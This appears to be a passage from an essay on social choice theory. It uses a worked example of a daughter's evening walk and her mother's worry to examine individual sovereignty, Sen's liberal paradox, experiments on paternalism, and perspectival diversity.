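With both weights equal to 1, the feeling model gives 5 − 2 = +3, so society favours the walk. Tripling the mother's weight gives 5 − 6 = −1, so society favours Aditi staying in. The answer changes when the mother's weight passes 2.5 times Aditi's. In the preference model, sovereignty excludes the part of the mother's utility that contains the 2, so Aditi goes whatever weight society gives her mother.

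If effects on others set the limits of a person's private sphere, then what matters is what happens to the mother's value, which is the same in both models. With only two states, her objection is weak by Saari and Petron's test, so Aditi may go. The strictest version of this view treats a choice as private only if nobody else minds it, so under that version Aditi doesn't get the choice in either model.

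### When only two evenings are possible

In the feeling model, sovereignty alone does not require society to use the formula 5a − 2m. If "home and calm" and "out and worried" are the only possibilities, neither woman's world can change without the other's changing too. As with Mori's three houses, sovereignty therefore does not apply, and society may rank the two evenings either way.

The women's preferences also don't show what each wants for herself. Aditi gains 5 by moving from one evening to the other. This may be because she likes being out, or because she dislikes it by 1 and enjoys her mother's worry by 6. The second explanation is implausible, but her ranking of the two evenings is consistent with both.

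Parikh's remark that a lion goes hungry if a deer stays alive has the same structure. If the lion has nothing else to eat, either the deer lives and the lion goes hungry, or the deer is eaten and the lion is fed, so neither animal's fate can be decided without deciding the other's.

A phone call changes Aditi's case. Suppose she can ring when she gets to the shop, and her mother is then calm. There are now three possible states:

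| | Aditi's value | Mother's value |
|---|---|---|
| Home and calm | 0 | 0 |
| Out and worried | 5 | −2 |
| Out and calm | 5 | 0 |

"Home and calm" and "out and calm" differ only in Aditi's world, so sovereignty requires society to rank them as she does. "Out and calm" and "out and worried" differ only in her mother's world, so society must rank them as her mother does. "Out and calm" therefore comes first, whatever the weights. The weights matter only if the call fails and society has to compare "home and calm" with "out and worried".

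The strong version of the Pareto principle selects "out and calm" even without the rights, since nobody prefers either of the other states to it. But suppose the call is a nuisance that lowers Aditi's utility by 0.5, and that whether she rings is part of her world. Staying in and going out with a call still differ only in her world, and she prefers going out by 4.5, so that choice is hers. Going out without ringing differs from each of the others in both women's worlds, so sovereignty doesn't rank it against them, and society may insist on the call or not. If society uses the weighted sum, it prefers the walk with a call whenever 4.5a is more than 5a − 2m, which is true once the mother's weight exceeds a quarter of Aditi's. A game form can include such a rule, which many families have, by leaving the walk without a call off Aditi's list.

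Saari and Petron's test handles the call less well. Suppose the call leaves the mother slightly uneasy, at −0.5. She then ranks Aditi's staying in first, the walk with a call second and the silent walk third. Because the walk with a call ranks between the other two, her objection to the silent walk over staying in is strong, and Aditi loses the right to make that choice. But Aditi keeps the right to choose the walk with a call over staying in, and the silent walk over the walk with a call, because her mother objects only weakly to each. Those two rights rule out staying in and the walk with a call, so society chooses the silent walk, even though the test was meant to stop Aditi from choosing it over staying in.

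### What the worry depends on

The call also helps to show which model fits. If the mother's worry depends on what she believes, good news removes it, and she would worry just as much if Aditi were upstairs but she thought Aditi was out. If she minds the walk itself, the call makes no difference and she stays at −2.

Many mothers would be somewhere in between. If a reassuring call brings this mother from −2 to −0.5, then 1.5 of her loss was a feeling and the other 0.5 is a preference about where Aditi is. Separating the two can change the verdict. With the mother's weight at three times Aditi's, counting the whole loss as a feeling gave −1, but counting only the 1.5 gives 5 − 4.5 = +0.5, so Aditi goes.

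If worry depends on belief, though, Aditi could also prevent it by sneaking out of the window. A mother who thinks her daughter is asleep upstairs is as calm as one who has just had a call from her, and the feeling model gives both evenings the same values. Yet many mothers would rather worry than be fooled, and Mori's assumptions exclude that preference. If the mother's world contains what she believes and Aditi's world contains where Aditi is, then whether the belief is true depends on both worlds together.

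Suppose a fair coin toss decides both where Aditi is and what her mother believes. In the first lottery, heads means that Aditi is at home and her mother believes it, and tails means that Aditi is out and her mother believes that. In the second, Aditi is again at home on heads and out on tails, but her mother believes the opposite each time. Each woman's own prospects are the same in both lotteries, so mutual independence requires the mother to be indifferent between them. If she wants to know the truth, she prefers the first lottery, so Mori's first theorem does not cover her.

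Beliefs about danger don't explain all of a mother's distress either, because disapproval can hurt as much as fear. A mother may be miserable all evening because she thinks daughters should not go out alone, and a call from the shop only confirms that hers has. The feeling model counts that misery in full, but it would also have to count a neighbour's misery over your pink walls, and people would gain by being upset or claiming to be. The preference model protects Aditi from all this, but it treats her mother's terror as one more opinion.

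A reasonable way to separate fear from disapproval is to ask what would relieve the mother's distress. Fear for Aditi's safety ends when her mother learns that she is safe, which is possible without keeping Aditi at home. Distress from disapproval ends only if Aditi lives differently or her mother changes her mind. On this test, the fear belongs in the mother's world and the disapproval is a preference about Aditi's. Hard cases remain, such as a mother who expects disaster whenever her daughter goes out and whom no call can reassure.

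The numbers also omit Aditi's age, which most people would ask about first. If she is thirty, few would think her mother's loss of 2 has any bearing on whether she may go, and if she is six, few would let her own gain of 5 decide the matter.

### Experiments on preferences about other people's choices

The preference model assumes that people care what happens in somebody else's world even when their own stays the same. Economists have tested this in settings where the other person's wishes are known. Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, invited people to donate to a diabetes patient who smoked. The patient was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the market price. A donor who cared only about the patient's well-being as the patient judged it should therefore have preferred to give cash. For example, if patches cost 100 and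 the patient would pay at most 60 for them, the patient would value a gift of patches at 60 and the same amount in cash at 100.

The donors did the opposite. Average donations were 40% higher in the group that could give patches than in the group that could give money. When people could give both, more than 90% of the donations were in patches. The results held up in three further experiments, which varied the framing, used food stamps instead of money, and used exercise instead of patches.

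People also like to give goods when they know the recipient well. In the experiment reported in *Directed Giving* (2015), people in urban Mozambique decided how much of a large sum to share with the person closest to them outside their household. When they could give goods as well as cash, they shared more in total and gave a large fraction in goods. Their reasons may have differed from the concern with health seen in Sweden, since a gift of goods can also express affection or be easier for the recipient to keep.

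Neither experiment involved removing options. A smoker who receives patches can still smoke, whereas a mother who locks the door takes an option away. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) studied removal directly in *What Motivates Paternalism?* In Cologne in 2018, 303 participants, called Choice Architects, decided which options a later participant, the Chooser, would have. Each option paid one sum that day and another six months later, and taking more that day meant getting less overall. On one menu, the Chooser could get €15 in six months, or €2 that day and €9 later, or €4 that day and €2 later. The Choice Architect could remove one or two of the three options.

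The design excluded most of the usual reasons for interfering. The Choice Architects' own pay did not depend on what they removed. They could send advice, so they did not need to remove an option to express a view. Each Chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one could not spare him a temptation. The remaining reason to interfere was the Choice Architect's view of what the Chooser ought to get.

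On average, the Choice Architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. Most of those who interfered meant well. After removing options, they judged the smaller set better for the Chooser in 65% of cases and worse in about a quarter. Delaying every payment by a week, which removes the temptation of immediate cash, did not reduce the interference, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience itself.

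The Choice Architects did pay some attention to the Choosers' feelings. In one part of the experiment, Choosers described themselves as patient or impatient and said whether they were happy with this. The Choice Architects let an impatient person who was happy that way take about €0.31 more on the day than an impatient person with regrets, on a menu where the most anyone could take was €5. But they also projected their own tastes. More patient Choice Architects imposed more patience, and people wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they would themselves. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) reports that Choice Architects who learned the other person's preference relied on it and on their own preference to a similar extent when deciding what to impose.

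This is good evidence that the preference model describes something real, at least among strangers and for small sums. The Choice Architects had nothing at stake, and many still wanted to shape someone else's outcome. It also complicates the case for ignoring such preferences, because people who sincerely want to help are harder to dismiss than Sen's nosy majority. The better reason to discount their wishes is that they misjudge the person they mean to help. A mother who wouldn't enjoy the walk herself may think that Aditi gains 1 from it, when Aditi actually gains 5.

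The experiment also offers some support for Suzumura's idea of a liberal, who has a preference about another person's life and asks society not to count it. In the main part of the experiment, 38.3% of the Choice Architects never removed an option, yet they advised against impatient options in much the same pattern as everyone else. One participant who removed nothing explained, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

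### Who describes the evening

Aditi and her mother may disagree about which model fits. Aditi may say that she went for a walk and that her mother has views about it, while her mother may say that Aditi left her at home sick with worry. They would then disagree about whether the walk changed only Aditi's world or her mother's as well.

Philosophers call this kind of difference perspectival diversity. Hun Chung's *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* (2018) adds it to Sen's framework by including each person's perspective, as well as her preferences, in the input to a social choice, so people can see the same social state differently. Chung's results imply that a social choice consistent with basic rights can quickly become impossible as perspectives grow more diverse. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020), Chung proves that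 rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle, although some had hoped that allowing for different perspectives would soften Sen's paradox.

Aditi's evening illustrates the difficulty, though it is not Chung's example. Suppose society lets each person decide between any two states that differ in her world as she describes them. In Aditi's description, the choice between staying in and going out is hers, but in her mother's description it is her mother's as well. If society accepts both claims, both women are decisive over the same pair of states, and because they disagree, no state is left to choose. Society can avoid this by adopting one description for everybody, but then whoever picks the description largely decides whether Aditi may go out.

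*Diversity and rights* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that people with different perspectives can probably resolve their disagreements consistently if society defines rights properly. Defining them as rights to act may be promising, because people then need to agree less about what a state contains. Aditi and her mother can both tell whether Aditi has opened the front door, even if they never agree on whose evening it changed. They would still have to settle whether she may open it, and each would argue from her own description of what that changes.
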